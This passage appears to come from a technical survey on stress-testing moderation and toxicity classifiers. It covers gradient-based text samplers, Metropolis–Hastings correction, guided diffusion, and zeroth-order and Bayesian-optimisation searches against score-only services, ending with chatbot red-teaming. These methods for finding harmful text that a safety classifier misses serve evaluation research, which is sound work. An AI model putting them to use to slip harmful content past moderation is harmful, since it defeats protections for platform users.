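Liu and colleagues use a related correction in their evaluation method. They sort sampled inputs into bins by the model's output, have people judge a few inputs from each bin, and estimate how many of all possible inputs belong in each. Suppose a moderation classifier flags 1,000 texts, of which 100 have very high scores and 900 have scores just above the threshold. If judges find 90% of the first group harmful and 20% of the second, the overall precision (the share of flagged texts that are harmful) is 27%. An unweighted average of the two rates would be 55%. On a toy model with 100 million possible inputs, few enough to check exhaustively, the estimates came very close to the true values.

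The result still depends on how the tester weights the texts. Liu and colleagues weight every possible input equally, while the correction above uses the weight a language model assigns to each text. Neither weighting matches the comments people post, so neither gives the error rate that a platform's users would experience.

### The classifier's own logits as an energy

A classifier can supply an energy without a separate language model. Before it produces probabilities, a typical classifier calculates one number for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, observed that the same logits define energies. If f(x)[y] is the logit of label y for input x, then

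U(x, y) = −f(x)[y]

U(x) = −log Σ_y exp(f(x)[y])

The first formula gives the energy of an input together with a label, and the second gives the energy of the input alone. Subtracting the second energy from the first gives −log p(y | x), the ordinary classifier term.

Suppose a classifier gives one text logits of 1 for "harmful" and 3 for "harmless", and gives another text logits of 6 and 8. Both texts have an 88% probability of being harmless, because that probability depends only on the difference between the logits. But their energies are −3.1 and −8.1, so the second text is about 148 times as probable under the distribution that the logits define.

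Ordinary training does not constrain this shared level, since adding the same number to both logits leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so there is no reason to expect it to measure fluency. Grathwohl and colleagues trained their model to make the energy meaningful by raising the probability of real images as well as of correct labels. It classified 92.9% of a standard set of small images correctly, compared with 95.8% for a conventional classifier, and it could also generate recognisable images. Their experiments did not cover text. A tester with an ordinary moderation classifier can still use its logits for the classifier term, but should use a language model for fluency. Someone who sees only the final probabilities cannot recover the shared level.

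### No term measures harm

None of these terms measures whether a text is actually harmful. The classifier term uses only the score from the classifier being tested. In *Mix and Match*, the sampler generated sentences meant to have a chosen sentiment. The classifier in the energy function detected that sentiment in 94 to 96% of them, but a separate classifier detected it in only 65 to 69%. Wichers and colleagues found a similar gap between their two classifiers.

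One way to avoid the gap is to draw inputs from a source whose correct label is known in advance. Booth and colleagues could do this with computer-drawn scenes. They excluded every scene of a certain kind, so the classifier was wrong whenever it confidently reported that kind. In one scene containing only cylinders and cubes, it was 97% confident that there was a sphere.

No such source exists for harmful text, and a prompt is an imperfect substitute. To build the *ToxiGen* dataset, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 example sentences that were either toxic or harmless and had it write more of the same kind. For part of the dataset, they scored candidate continuations by a weighted sum of the language model's log-probability and the log-probability that a classifier assigned to the label opposite to the prompt's. This sum is the fluency and classifier terms with the sign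 reversed. When the prompt was toxic, the classifier term pushed the text's toxicity score down, so the prompt had to keep the text harmful.

Human judges then labelled texts from 62 toxic prompts, each used once with the classifier term and once without. They found 68% of the texts toxic without the term and 40% with it. Lowering the classifier's score had apparently made many of the texts less harmful, so the classifier was often right to pass them. But in a larger sample, where the two methods did not share prompts, 58% were toxic without the term and 67% with it, so the term's effect on real harm is uncertain. Of the texts written with the term from toxic prompts, the judges found 60% in the first sample and 33% in the larger one not toxic. A tester who assumed that toxic prompts always produce toxic texts would have counted every one of these that the classifier passed as missed harm.

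## How does Langevin sampling work on text, and does it sample what it should?

An energy function gives every text x a probability p(x), but there are too many texts to calculate every probability and sample directly. Testers instead use a Markov chain, which starts from some text and repeatedly changes it at random. The rules for these changes are meant to make each text x turn up with frequency p(x) in the long run. A sampler is faithful if its long-run distribution is the one its energy function defines. An unfaithful sampler can still find individual failures, but it doesn't give a sound estimate of how common they are.

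Purely random changes don't work, because nearly all of them make a fluent text worse. Gibbs sampling, a standard method, changes one position at a time and needs the exact probability of every token there, so it must evaluate U once for each token in the vocabulary. Langevin sampling uses the gradient to favour promising changes. Computing the gradient takes one forward and one backward pass and requires full access to every model in the energy function, including the classifier.

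### The update and its noise

Each step of Langevin sampling replaces the current point x with

x' = x − (α/2) ∇U(x) + √α ξ

Here α is the step size, and ξ is a list of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The middle term is half a step down the gradient, and the last term is Gaussian noise.

Without the noise, Langevin sampling would only search for the lowest energy. In the toy example with U(x) = (x − 1)², x would approach 1 and stay there. The noise keeps pushing x away while the gradient pulls it back, so the chain keeps moving and visits low-energy values more often than high-energy ones.

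The factors α/2 and √α balance the gradient against the noise. With α = 0.01 and x at 0, the gradient moves x by 0.01, while the noise typically moves it by 0.1, so a single step is mostly noise. But over 100 steps on a constant slope, each would move x by about 1 in total, because the gradient always points in the same direction while the noise partly cancels out. With more noise, the chain would visit high energies too often, and with less, it would stay too close to the minimum.

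Even without tokens, the balance is exact only for very small steps. In the toy example, exp(−U) describes a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 0.5. The chain's long-run variance is 1/(2 − α), which is 0.503 for α = 0.01 but 1 for α = 1, twice the correct value.

### COLD, MuCoLa and Structured Voronoi Sampling

A language model or classifier can take any vector in place of a token's embedding, so the Langevin update works on embeddings without modification. But the updated vector almost never matches a real token's embedding, and the best-known samplers differ in how they map it to a token.

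COLD (Qin et al., 2022) lets the vectors move freely and chooses tokens only at the end of the run. Each vector is a weighted average of token embeddings, like the Gumbel-softmax mixtures described earlier. COLD chooses the tokens from left to right, picking ones whose embeddings are close to the vectors and to which the language model assigns high probability. Pynadath and Zhang note that researchers have also used the COLD approach to red-team language models.

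MuCoLa, by Kumar and colleagues (2022), returns to a token after every step:

x' = Proj(x − (α/2) ∇U(x) + √α ξ)

Projecting after every step can stall an ordinary gradient search, as the earlier example showed. MuCoLa can escape such a stall because the noise sometimes moves a vector past the midpoint between two tokens.

Structured Voronoi Sampling, by Amini, Du and Cotterell (2023), divides the embedding space into cells, one for each token, containing the points nearer to that token than to any other. The sampler gives each cell a bell-shaped density centred on its token. It moves through the cells by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a relative of Langevin sampling that follows the gradient for several steps between additions of noise, and returns the token whose cell it ends in.

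### Why they miss their targets

According to *Principled Gradient-Based MCMC for Conditional Sampling of Text* (Du, Amini and colleagues, 2024), all three samplers are unfaithful on real language models, each for a different reason. This is the published version of the paper whose penalty on distant swaps came up earlier.

COLD samples from exp(−U) over all vectors, but the target is exp(−U) over token embeddings only. Du and colleagues illustrate the difference with one-word texts in which "water" and "beer" have equal energy and so should appear equally often. COLD is about equally likely to end near either word, but "beer" has slang synonyms close by, such as "booze", and many of the vectors that land near "beer" are converted to one of those instead. As a result, "beer" may appear several times less often than "water".

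MuCoLa's update uses only the gradients of U at the token embeddings, which don't determine U's values there. Suppose the toy energy were 4 lower everywhere beyond x = 2.5, with a smooth ramp between 1.5 and 2.5. The token at 3 would then have an energy of 0 and should be as common as the token at 1. But the gradients at the tokens would be the same as before, so MuCoLa would return the token at 3 exactly as often as with the original energy, and that frequency can be correct for at most one of the two energies.

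Structured Voronoi Sampling, as designed, would sample tokens with the correct probabilities. It places a Gaussian in each token's cell, cuts off the part that falls outside, and multiplies the rest by a factor that makes up for the loss. Calculating this factor requires integrating the Gaussian over a cell with hundreds of dimensions, which is infeasible. The working version leaves the factors out, so it samples tokens in small cells too rarely.

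The toy tokens at 0, 0.5, 1 and 3 show how large these errors can be. The table gives each token's long-run share of samples. The COLD shares are for very small steps, followed by rounding to the nearest token at the end. The MuCoLa shares are for a step size of 1, and the bell curves in the last column have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Token | Energy | Correct share | COLD | MuCoLa | Structured Voronoi Sampling |
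|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 17% | 14% | 23% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 36% | 22% | 17% | 24% |
| 1 | 0 | 46% | 56% | 44% | 54% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8% | 8% | 16% | 1.4% |

The token at 0.5 has close neighbours on both sides, and every sampler returns it too rarely. The token at 3 has a large region to itself, so MuCoLa returns it almost 19 times as often as it should. If that token stood for gibberish, a tester would read 16 useless samples in every 100 instead of about one.

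Du and colleagues ran a similar check on sequences of five tokens arranged in a ring. Each token is −1 or +1, and the energy is lower when neighbours agree. Only 32 such sequences exist, so they could calculate the correct distribution exactly. COLD's long-run distribution was far from it. MuCoLa's came close for some step sizes but never matched it. Du and colleagues suggest this may explain why MuCoLa produces better text than COLD.

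Structured Voronoi Sampling passed the ring experiment. The experiment has only two tokens, placed symmetrically, so their cells are the same size and the missing factors make no difference. The case against the method therefore rests on the argument about cell sizes.

### A proposal made of real tokens

Du and colleagues repair the method by never leaving the tokens. Before projection, MuCoLa's next point follows a normal distribution centred on

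μ = x − (α/2) ∇U(x)

They skip the projection and give each token embedding x' a probability proportional to the height of that bell curve at x':

q(x' | x) ∝ exp(−‖x' − μ‖² / 2α)

Here q is the proposal distribution, which gives the chance of suggesting x' as the next text when the current text is x. Expanding the square gives three terms:

‖x' − μ‖² / 2α = ½ ∇U(x) · (x' − x) + ‖x' − x‖² / 2α + (α/8) ‖∇U(x)‖²

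The last term is the same for every x', so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. That leaves

q(x' | x) ∝ exp(−½ ∇U(x) · (x' − x) − ‖x' − x‖² / 2α)

The first part contains half the estimated change in U from the section on token swaps. The second part penalizes distance, and the penalty is stronger when the step size is smaller.

In the toy example, if α = 1 and the current token is at 0, where the gradient is −2, the formula becomes exp(x' − x'²/2).

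| Proposed token | exp(x' − x'²/2) | Chance of proposing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 1.00 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 34% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 38% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 5% |

The token at 3, which the simple ranking of swaps put first, now comes last.

The formula splits into a separate calculation for each token position, so the sampler can propose changes at every position at once. A text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 needs a million numbers, all available from one gradient. On GPT-2, large differences in a few embedding coordinates dominated the squared-distance penalty. Du and colleagues therefore allow other powers, such as the sum of absolute differences, and call the sampler p-NCG.

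### Metropolis–Hastings correction

The proposal alone still doesn't sample from the target distribution. In the toy example with α = 1, μ happens to be 1 whatever the current token is, so the probabilities in the table are also the long-run shares. The token at 3 would make up 5% of samples instead of 0.8%.

Metropolis–Hastings correction is a procedure from the 1950s, generalised in 1970, that turns almost any proposal into a faithful sampler. After proposing x', the chain moves there only with probability

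a(x' | x) = min{1, [p(x') q(x | x')] / [p(x) q(x' | x)]}

If the sampler rejects the move, it stays at x and counts x again as a sample. The acceptance formula contains a ratio of two probabilities, so the normalizing constant Z, which can't be computed, cancels.

Under the target distribution, the token at 3 is only 0.050 times as probable as the token at 0. The chance of proposing a move from 0 to 3 is 5%, and the chance of proposing the return move is 23%, which is 4.5 times as high. Multiplying 0.050 by 4.5 gives 0.22, so the chain accepts a move from 0 to 3 about 22% of the time. The same calculation gives 1.65 for a move from 0 to 1, so the chain always accepts that move, as it does a move from 0 to 0.5.

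This works because, once the chain has the correct shares, it moves between any two tokens equally often in each direction. Suppose it has those shares, so that out of 1,000 steps 170 start at 0 and 462 start at 1. From 0, it proposes 1 in 38% of steps and always accepts, so about 65 steps go from 0 to 1. From 1, it proposes 0 in 23% of steps and accepts 61% of those proposals, so about 65 steps go back. Because the moves between each pair cancel out, the shares stay the same. If the chain can also reach every text from every other, it approaches these shares from any starting point.

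A corrected sampler with a poor proposal still samples the right distribution, but slowly, because the chain rejects most moves. The correction can't fix MuCoLa because it requires calculating q in both directions. MuCoLa's probability of moving from one token to another is the mass of a Gaussian inside the second token's cell, which is the same infeasible integral as before. The approximate methods Du and colleagues tried for such integrals barely worked beyond 100 dimensions, while GPT-2's embeddings have around 1,000.

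Correction can also work without gradients. The sampler in *Mix and Match* takes its proposals from BERT, which is trained to predict hidden tokens from the words on both sides. The gradient is more useful with a left-to-right language model, which has no such ready-made proposals.

### Why tiny steps are no substitute

The errors come from steps of finite size. For energies that are quadratic in the embeddings, such as the toy energy, Du and colleagues prove that the uncorrected proposal approaches the right distribution as α shrinks to 0. They also prove that relying on very small steps instead of the correction is useless in practice.

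The mixing time t(ε) is the number of steps a chain needs to come within ε of its long-run distribution from any starting text. Du and colleagues measure the distance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts. For quadratic energies and the uncorrected proposal, they show that

t(ε) ≥ ((c₁/Z) exp(c₂/2α) − 1) log(1/2ε)

where c₁, c₂ and Z do not depend on the step size. The derivation shows that c₂ is the smallest distance between two different texts, raised to the power used in the penalty. As α shrinks, the time required grows exponentially.

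The reason is that tokens have gaps between them. A chain on a continuous line can move by a small amount, but a chain that must land on a token either crosses the whole gap or stays where it is. From the toy token at 0, with a step size of 0.02, the sampler proposes a change about once in 315 steps. Halving the step size to 0.01 reduces this to about once in 163,000.

The theorem gives a minimum running time for uncorrected sampling on a simple kind of energy. It does not show how long a corrected sampler must run on a real language model, which could also be very long. A corrected chain is faithful to its target distribution only in the long run, so one that stops early may have explored only texts near its seed. Running several chains from different seeds can reveal this problem, although they might all miss the same group of texts.

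### What the corrected samplers achieved

Du and colleagues point out that a faithful sampler does not necessarily produce better text. An unfaithful one might approach its own distribution faster, or its bias might compensate for a flawed energy function. They therefore compared the samplers in experiments.

A second corrected sampler, Gibbs with Langevin, was introduced alongside p-NCG. It changes one token per step and never proposes keeping the same token. This helps late in a run, once the sentence has taken shape, because p-NCG then proposes at most one change per step, and none in about 15% of steps. A hybrid method from the same paper starts with p-NCG and then switches to Gibbs with Langevin.

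Du and colleagues first sampled 20-token texts from GPT-2, starting from random tokens and with no other term in the energy. GPT-2 can also generate text directly, one token at a time, so they estimated the correct average energy from 2,000 direct samples. The two corrected samplers quickly reached that average, while MuCoLa's energy fell at first but never reached it. This is good evidence that MuCoLa samples from the wrong distribution, but weaker evidence that the other two sample from the right one, because samplers with quite different distributions can have the same average energy. Exact sampling also doesn't give the lowest possible average energy, as Du and colleagues claim it does, since a sampler that always returned GPT-2's most probable text would have a lower one.

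The next experiment is closer to a classifier test because its energy function includes a classifier. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on short restaurant descriptions and used each method to generate descriptions of seven types of food, such as Italian or Japanese. Each method produced 20 texts per type, 140 in total, each 20 tokens long. The researchers used a separate classifier, not part of the energy function, to check whether each text matched the requested type. Two further tasks used GPT-2 Large. The first was to generate text with positive or negative film-review sentiment. The second, infilling, was to generate the rest of a sentence around three fixed tokens.

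| Method | Food: success | Food: perplexity | Sentiment: success | Sentiment: perplexity | Infilling: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without control | 0.12 | 5.1 | 0.55 | 21.3 | not tested |
| MuCoLa | 0.58 | 33.1 | 0.66 | 85.7 | 95.4 |
| Structured Voronoi Sampling | 0.92 | 13.9 | 0.84 | 32.7 | 77.2 |
| p-NCG | 0.96 | 6.8 | 0.92 | 39.0 | 71.5 |
| Hybrid | 0.99 | 5.2 | 0.96 | 23.6 | 55.1 |

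The hybrid matched the requested food in 99% of texts and was about as fluent as uncontrolled GPT-2. MuCoLa matched it in 58% and was much less fluent, though its perplexity, which averaged 33, varied too widely for the average to mean much. On infilling, the hybrid's perplexity was close to that of the original human-written sentences (57.4).

The food and sentiment results don't isolate the effect of faithfulness. In the food task, Du and colleagues tuned the weight of the classifier term separately for each method, using 2 for MuCoLa, 1.5 for Structured Voronoi Sampling and 1.25 for the corrected samplers. The methods therefore had different target distributions. A lower weight should improve fluency but reduce success, yet the hybrid did better on both, so the weights probably don't explain its lead. The infilling comparison is cleaner because it has no classifier weight to tune.

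Low perplexity is also a poor sign of correct sampling. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* with a simple generator that chooses each token from the one before it. When they exaggerated the generator's preference for probable tokens, the perplexity of its text under GPT-2 Large fell from 688.4 to 1.27, but the text lost almost all its variety. The hybrid's fluency does not seem to come from a similar loss of variety. On the food task, 68% of its three-token sequences were distinct, compared with 51% for MuCoLa, although it used fewer distinct single tokens.

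Like the method of Guo and colleagues, the samplers can replace tokens but not insert or delete them, so the tester must set the length in advance. Many of the restaurant descriptions stop mid-sentence, and one ends "is inexpensive and is not family".

### Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing

Pynadath and Zhang (2025) also keep their sampler on real tokens but put more of the work on the language model. Their method, Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing, uses two token sequences, a response Y and a guide B. Given a prompt X, it defines their joint probability as

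P(Y, B | X) ∝ P_LM(Y | X, B) · exp(f(B | X))

Here f is high when a sequence satisfies the constraint, so −f plays the part of the classifier term.

The method starts with an ordinary response from the language model and copies it into B. It uses the gradient of f to draw a new token at every position of B, favouring tokens that should raise f. The language model then rewrites the response from left to right, with a penalty on each token that grows with its squared distance from the token at that position in B. The method repeats this several times and returns the response that best satisfies the constraint.

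The gradient passes through f but not through the language model's writing process, which saves time. The method produced 23.2 tokens per second, compared with 9.5 for BOLT, a 2023 method that steers a language model by adding continuous vectors to its token scores. It also kept changing many tokens throughout a 50-step run, while BOLT changed fewer and fewer and its text became less fluent.

Pynadath and Zhang tested the methods on generating positive continuations of a prompt. The middle columns give the average probability of positive sentiment according to the classifier used in the search and two others, one trained on Yelp reviews and one on film reviews.

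| Method | Search classifier | Yelp classifier | Film-review classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 0.697 | 0.515 | 0.670 | 15.9 |
| MuCoLa | 0.841 | 0.843 | 0.899 | 34.8 |
| BOLT | 0.903 | 0.747 | 0.878 | 9.9 |
| Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing | 0.992 | 0.894 | 0.975 | 11.8 |

The paper claims the best result on all three classifiers, but its method scored 0.894 on the Yelp classifier, while LM-Steer, which trains an adjustment to the language model, scored 0.900. That difference is within the margin of error, and LM-Steer's text had a perplexity of 72.2. The new method scored higher on the search classifier, at 0.992, than on the Yelp one, so some of its apparent success may come from the search classifier's errors.

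They also tested each method on continuing 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts without toxic language, using Perspective to score the results. The highest toxicity score for each prompt averaged 0.211 for the new method and between 0.264 and 0.269 for the others. But Perspective rated 6.8% of the new method's texts toxic, the same share as BOLT's.

Here too, good text does not show that the method samples faithfully. The language model always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, a single gradient-guided step replaces a proper draw of B, and the method keeps only the best response. A tester could use the method to generate fluent candidates quickly, but could not correct for the classifier term by reweighting them as described in the previous section.

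### Guided diffusion as a successor

Discrete diffusion language models also avoid moving through embeddings that match no token. Most start with a fully masked text and fill in several positions at each step, using a network trained to predict masked tokens. A classifier can guide the choice of tokens, so guided diffusion can serve much the same purpose as Langevin sampling on text.

Filling several blanks at once brings back the problem of faithfulness. For example, if half of all texts are "hot soup" and half are "iced tea", a network that predicts each blank perfectly gives "hot" and "iced" 50% each, and "soup" and "tea" 50% each. A sampler that fills both blanks at once chooses each word independently, so a quarter of its texts will be "hot tea" and another quarter "iced soup". The p-NCG sampler also chooses its changes independently at each position, but its correction step accepts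 or rejects them based on the whole text.

Tang and colleagues measured this error without any guidance from a classifier. They built an artificial language in which each token depends only on the one before it. This let them calculate the correct prediction for every blank and use it in place of a trained network, so any remaining error had to come from the sampler. They generated 1,024-token texts with four published samplers, using between 8 and 1,024 steps. With few steps, all four produced the wrong frequencies of neighbouring tokens. Three approached the right frequencies only as the number of steps neared the number of tokens, which loses most of the speed advantage of filling blanks in parallel.

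The fourth, LLaDA, did not converge even then. It chooses which tokens to keep based on the network's confidence, and it concentrated on a small set of common patterns. Tang and colleagues think LLaDA depends on the kind of confidence a trained network has, so it may do better on real language.

A tester who wants to stay close to a seed can fix some tokens and let the model fill in the rest. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Score Mismatch and Set-Constrained Sampling in Zero-Shot Conditional Discrete Diffusion*, analyse this for models trained without such conditions. Fixing the known tokens at every step adds no bias of its own if the model was trained by blanking tokens out, but it can add bias if the model was trained by replacing tokens with random ones. They also propose a method for when each constrained position has a list of allowed words. It draws one combination of allowed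 words, with probabilities calculated from the model's outputs, then fixes those words and fills in the rest. A tester could use such lists to limit changes to synonyms approved by a person.

Guiding diffusion with a classifier adds another source of error. Huang and colleagues cite work that found bias in common ways of guiding discrete diffusion and reduced it with sequential Monte Carlo, which builds many partial samples in parallel and uses weights to decide which to copy and which to drop. A tester who wants samples to follow a known distribution therefore still needs a correction step when using guided diffusion instead of Langevin sampling.

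## What replaces the gradient when the classifier returns only a score?

When the classifier returns only a score, the tester can estimate the gradient from scores or use a method that doesn't need it. Langevin sampling and ranking token swaps both need the classifier's gradient. Evaluating an energy function takes only a score, because the tester can compute every term except the classifier's, namely fluency and closeness, on their own computer. Both options use up part of the query budget with each score.

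### Estimating a slope from two scores

Take a point x in embedding space and a direction u. If the tester moves x by a small multiple μ of u, the change in energy divided by μ approximates the slope in that direction:

[U(x + μu) − U(x)] / μ ≈ u · ∇U(x)

This slope is a single number, while the gradient has one entry per coordinate. Multiplying the slope by u gives a vector again, and the average of that vector over many random directions is the gradient. To see why, suppose the entries of u are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first entry of the vector is u₁ times the sum u₁∇₁U + u₂∇₂U + …, where ∇₁U is the gradient's first entry. On average u₁² is 1 and u₁u₂ is 0, so only ∇₁U remains, and the same holds for every other entry. With N random directions, the zeroth-order estimate is

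g = (1/N) Σ_i {[U(x + μu_i) − U(x)] / μ} u_i

This takes N + 1 scores. A more accurate version takes 2N scores and compares x + μu with x − μu, which cancels the main error that curvature adds to each slope.

The estimate also has a smoothing error. On average, g equals the gradient of U_μ, a blurred version of U whose value at x is the average of U at random points around x. For the toy energy (x − 1)², blurring only adds the constant μ², so the gradient stays correct. For U(x) = x³, the gradient at x = 1 is 3, but the gradient of U_μ there is 3 + 3μ², which is 3.03 for μ = 0.1 and 6 for μ = 1.

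A very small μ causes a different problem, because the estimate divides any error in the scores by μ. If a service rounds its scores to three decimals, the difference between two scores can be wrong by 0.001, and with μ = 0.01 the slope can be wrong by 0.1. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) describes the same trade-off for noisy measurements, with one error term that grows as μ shrinks and another that grows with μ.

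### The cost in queries

Estimating the gradient from random directions introduces error even when the slope along each direction is exact. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) shows that an estimate from one random direction in d dimensions has a variance of (d − 1)‖∇U‖². Averaging the estimates from N independent directions divides this variance by N.

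Even a short text of 20 tokens has d = 15,360 dimensions if each token's embedding has 768 numbers, a common size for small models.

| Method | Queries per step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two scores for every coordinate | 30,720 | A nearly exact gradient |
| Two scores for each of 50 random directions | 100 | A direction whose cosine with the gradient is about 0.06 |
| 50 substitutes at each of 20 positions | 1,000 | The exact effect of 1,000 single swaps |

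The cosine between the estimated and true gradients is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It is about 1/√(1 + d/N) for N directions in d dimensions, so 50 directions give 0.057. A small step along the estimate therefore lowers the energy only about 6% as much as an equal step along the true gradient. On a constant slope, 18 such steps would achieve as much as one exact step and take 1,800 queries instead of 30,720. However, they would also move the text about four times as far sideways as along the gradient, in directions unrelated to the classifier. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 5,000 directions.

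Choosing the directions at right angles to each other helps only when their number is a sizeable share of the number of dimensions. *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators* (Feng and Wang, 2022) shows that k such directions in n dimensions reduce the variance to the order of n/k − 1, which is zero when k equals n. With 50 directions in 15,360 dimensions, n/k − 1 is 306, compared with 307 for independent directions.

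The tester can try substitutions directly, without a gradient. A language model suggests 50 tokens that fit at each position, and the tester submits each altered text. Every score belongs to a real text, so no approximation is involved and no failure can disappear when the search returns to real tokens. The search is narrow, however. It covers 50 tokens per position out of perhaps 50,000, and it tests one swap at a time, so it can miss pairs of swaps that change the label only when combined. To build up several swaps, the tester has to repeat the search after each one, using about 1,000 queries each time. For a short text, this is still a better use of queries than estimating a gradient, which would only rank the swaps approximately.

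### Perturbing a generator instead of the text

A more basic problem with the zeroth-order estimate is that a moderation service accepts only text, and x + μu is not text. Moving each vector to the nearest token does not solve this. If μ is small, projection returns the original token, as in the stalled searches described earlier, so the tester gets the same score twice and estimates a slope of zero. If μ is large, the token changes, but the difference in scores then measures the effect of swapping one word for another instead of the slope at x.

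One way round this is to perturb the input of an open language model and submit the text that it generates. The tester runs this model, so its input embeddings can take any value. If X stands for the embeddings of a prompt, f(X) for the generated text and h for the service's score, the tester estimates the gradient of

Φ(X) = h(f(X))

The service receives only ordinary text, and the estimate needs no gradient from either model.

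The generated text still changes in jumps. If the generator always picks its most probable token, a tiny change to X usually leaves the text unchanged, so Φ is flat between sudden jumps. The blurring described above helps because the blurred function has a slope wherever the perturbations are large enough to cross some of those jumps. Sampling tokens from the generator's predicted probabilities also helps, since the probability of each text then changes smoothly with X.

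### A worked case from detoxification

*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) uses this approach to make language models write less toxic text. Its method, TIDE, makes 8 or 16 noisy copies of the prompt's embeddings, depending on the model. The model continues each copy for 20 tokens, and Perspective scores the continuations. TIDE combines the scores into a zeroth-order estimate, scales it to a fixed length and moves the prompt's embeddings one step against it. It repeats this until the new continuation scores below 0.5 or it has taken ten steps. A limit on the angle between the new and original embeddings keeps the prompt close to the original.

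They tested TIDE on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, with three continuations per prompt. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD), a competing method, uses a trained reward model to adjust the choice of each token. The table shows RAD's results at the setting where its fluency is closest to TIDE's.

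| Model | Toxic: no control | Toxic: RAD | Toxic: TIDE | Perplexity: no control | Perplexity: RAD | Perplexity: TIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 63.9% | 12.0% | 0.3% | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.8% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.5% | 20.2% | 0.3% | 4.3 | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The method needs few queries. Each step takes one score for the current prompt and one for each noisy copy, and the average run had between 1.6 and 3.2 steps. That makes about 15 scored texts per run for Qwen3 and 54 for Llama. The method needs more queries when the generator's choices are more random. In a further experiment at a higher temperature, Saglam and Kalogerias averaged the scores of eight continuations for the current prompt and for each noisy copy, so one step took 72 scored texts instead of 9.

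The toxicity rates favor TIDE because it uses Perspective's scores during the search and stops at the same threshold as the evaluation. RAD has no access to those scores. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore rescored the texts with Detoxify, an open classifier, and compared the highest toxicity per prompt. TIDE kept a clear lead on Qwen3 (0.091 against RAD's 0.237) and a smaller one on Gemma (0.112 against 0.145). The two methods were almost equal on GPT-2 Large (0.114 against 0.121) and Llama (0.123 against 0.127).

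It is also unclear how much of the success comes from the gradient. A ten-token prompt for GPT-2 Large has 12,800 coordinates, and by the formula above, eight directions give a cosine of about 0.025. Saglam and Kalogerias suggest that a rough direction is good enough. But the method also gets a new continuation after every step and keeps the first acceptable one. If the direction were useless and each new continuation had an even chance of scoring below 0.5, the average run would take about two steps, and 0.1% of prompts would still have a toxic continuation after ten steps. The actual figures for GPT-2 Large are 3.17 steps and 0.3%.

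Their tables have no baseline that spends the same number of queries on extra continuations and keeps the one with the lowest score. Taking steps in random directions would test more directly whether the estimated direction matters. They varied the number of noisy copies from 1 to 128, and although more copies should have improved the direction, toxicity did not fall steadily. They attribute this to the search settling in different local minima, but it would also fit if the direction mattered little. Anyone who adapts the method to test a classifier should run the extra-continuations baseline first.

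In every case, the tokens nearest to the optimised prompt's final embeddings were those of the original prompt, so the whole effect came from vectors that no user could type. This does not matter for a classifier test, because the test input is the continuation, which is real text.

A tester looking for missed harm would still have to check which low-scoring continuations were harmful. The study's results are based on the scores of two classifiers, so they do not show how many of TIDE's low-scoring continuations were harmful.

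### Sampling from energy values alone

The Metropolis–Hastings correction requires only energies and proposal probabilities, so a tester who sees only the classifier's scores can apply it to proposals from a language model. *Mix and Match* does this with BERT. Each proposal takes one query to the classifier, because the tester calculates the proposal probabilities and the fluency term locally and stores the current text's score.

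The acceptance probability becomes very simple if the proposals come from the same language model as the fluency term. Suppose the sampler cuts the text at a random position and has a left-to-right model write a new ending of the same length. The model's probabilities for the old and new endings then appear in both the energy and the proposal, and they cancel. With the classifier term −log(1 − s), a weight of 1 and no closeness term, what remains is

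a(x' | x) = min{1, (1 − s(x')) / (1 − s(x))}

If the current text has a harm score of 0.6 and the proposed text has a score of 0.2, the ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2, so the sampler always accepts the move. It accepts the reverse move half the time.

This sampler is faithful, so the tester can still use the samples to estimate how common failures are, as described earlier. However, its proposals do not depend on the classifier. If one fluent edit in 500 moves the text towards a failure, the sampler needs about 500 queries to find one. The tester cannot use a zeroth-order estimate to guide the proposals, because obtaining one would require submitting perturbed embeddings.

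### Learning from earlier queries

Bayesian optimisation uses earlier scores to predict the scores of texts not yet submitted, which neither the swap search nor the sampler does. It fits a statistical model to the scores collected so far, then submits the text whose prediction looks most promising.

The usual statistical model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar inputs have similar scores. For every candidate, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation that grows with distance from the inputs already tested. A common rule for choosing the next query is expected improvement:

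EI(x) = average of max(f(x) − f⁺, 0)

Here f is the quantity to maximise, f⁺ is the best value so far, and the average is over the model's predicted distribution of f. Suppose f⁺ is 0.5. Text A has a predicted value of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and text B has 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.30. The expected improvement is 0.004 for A and 0.045 for B. The rule picks B despite its lower prediction, because B could be much better than anything found so far.

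*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses Bayesian optimization to find user messages that draw offensive replies from chatbots and other generators, as scored by a classifier. The search starts from a pool of candidate messages, either written by people or generated by a language model, and represents each as a sentence embedding. After scoring a random selection, it repeatedly refits a Gaussian process to the scores and uses it to choose the next batch. An extended version can also edit the messages, using replacement words from a language model. It uses one Gaussian process to choose which message to edit and another to choose the edit.

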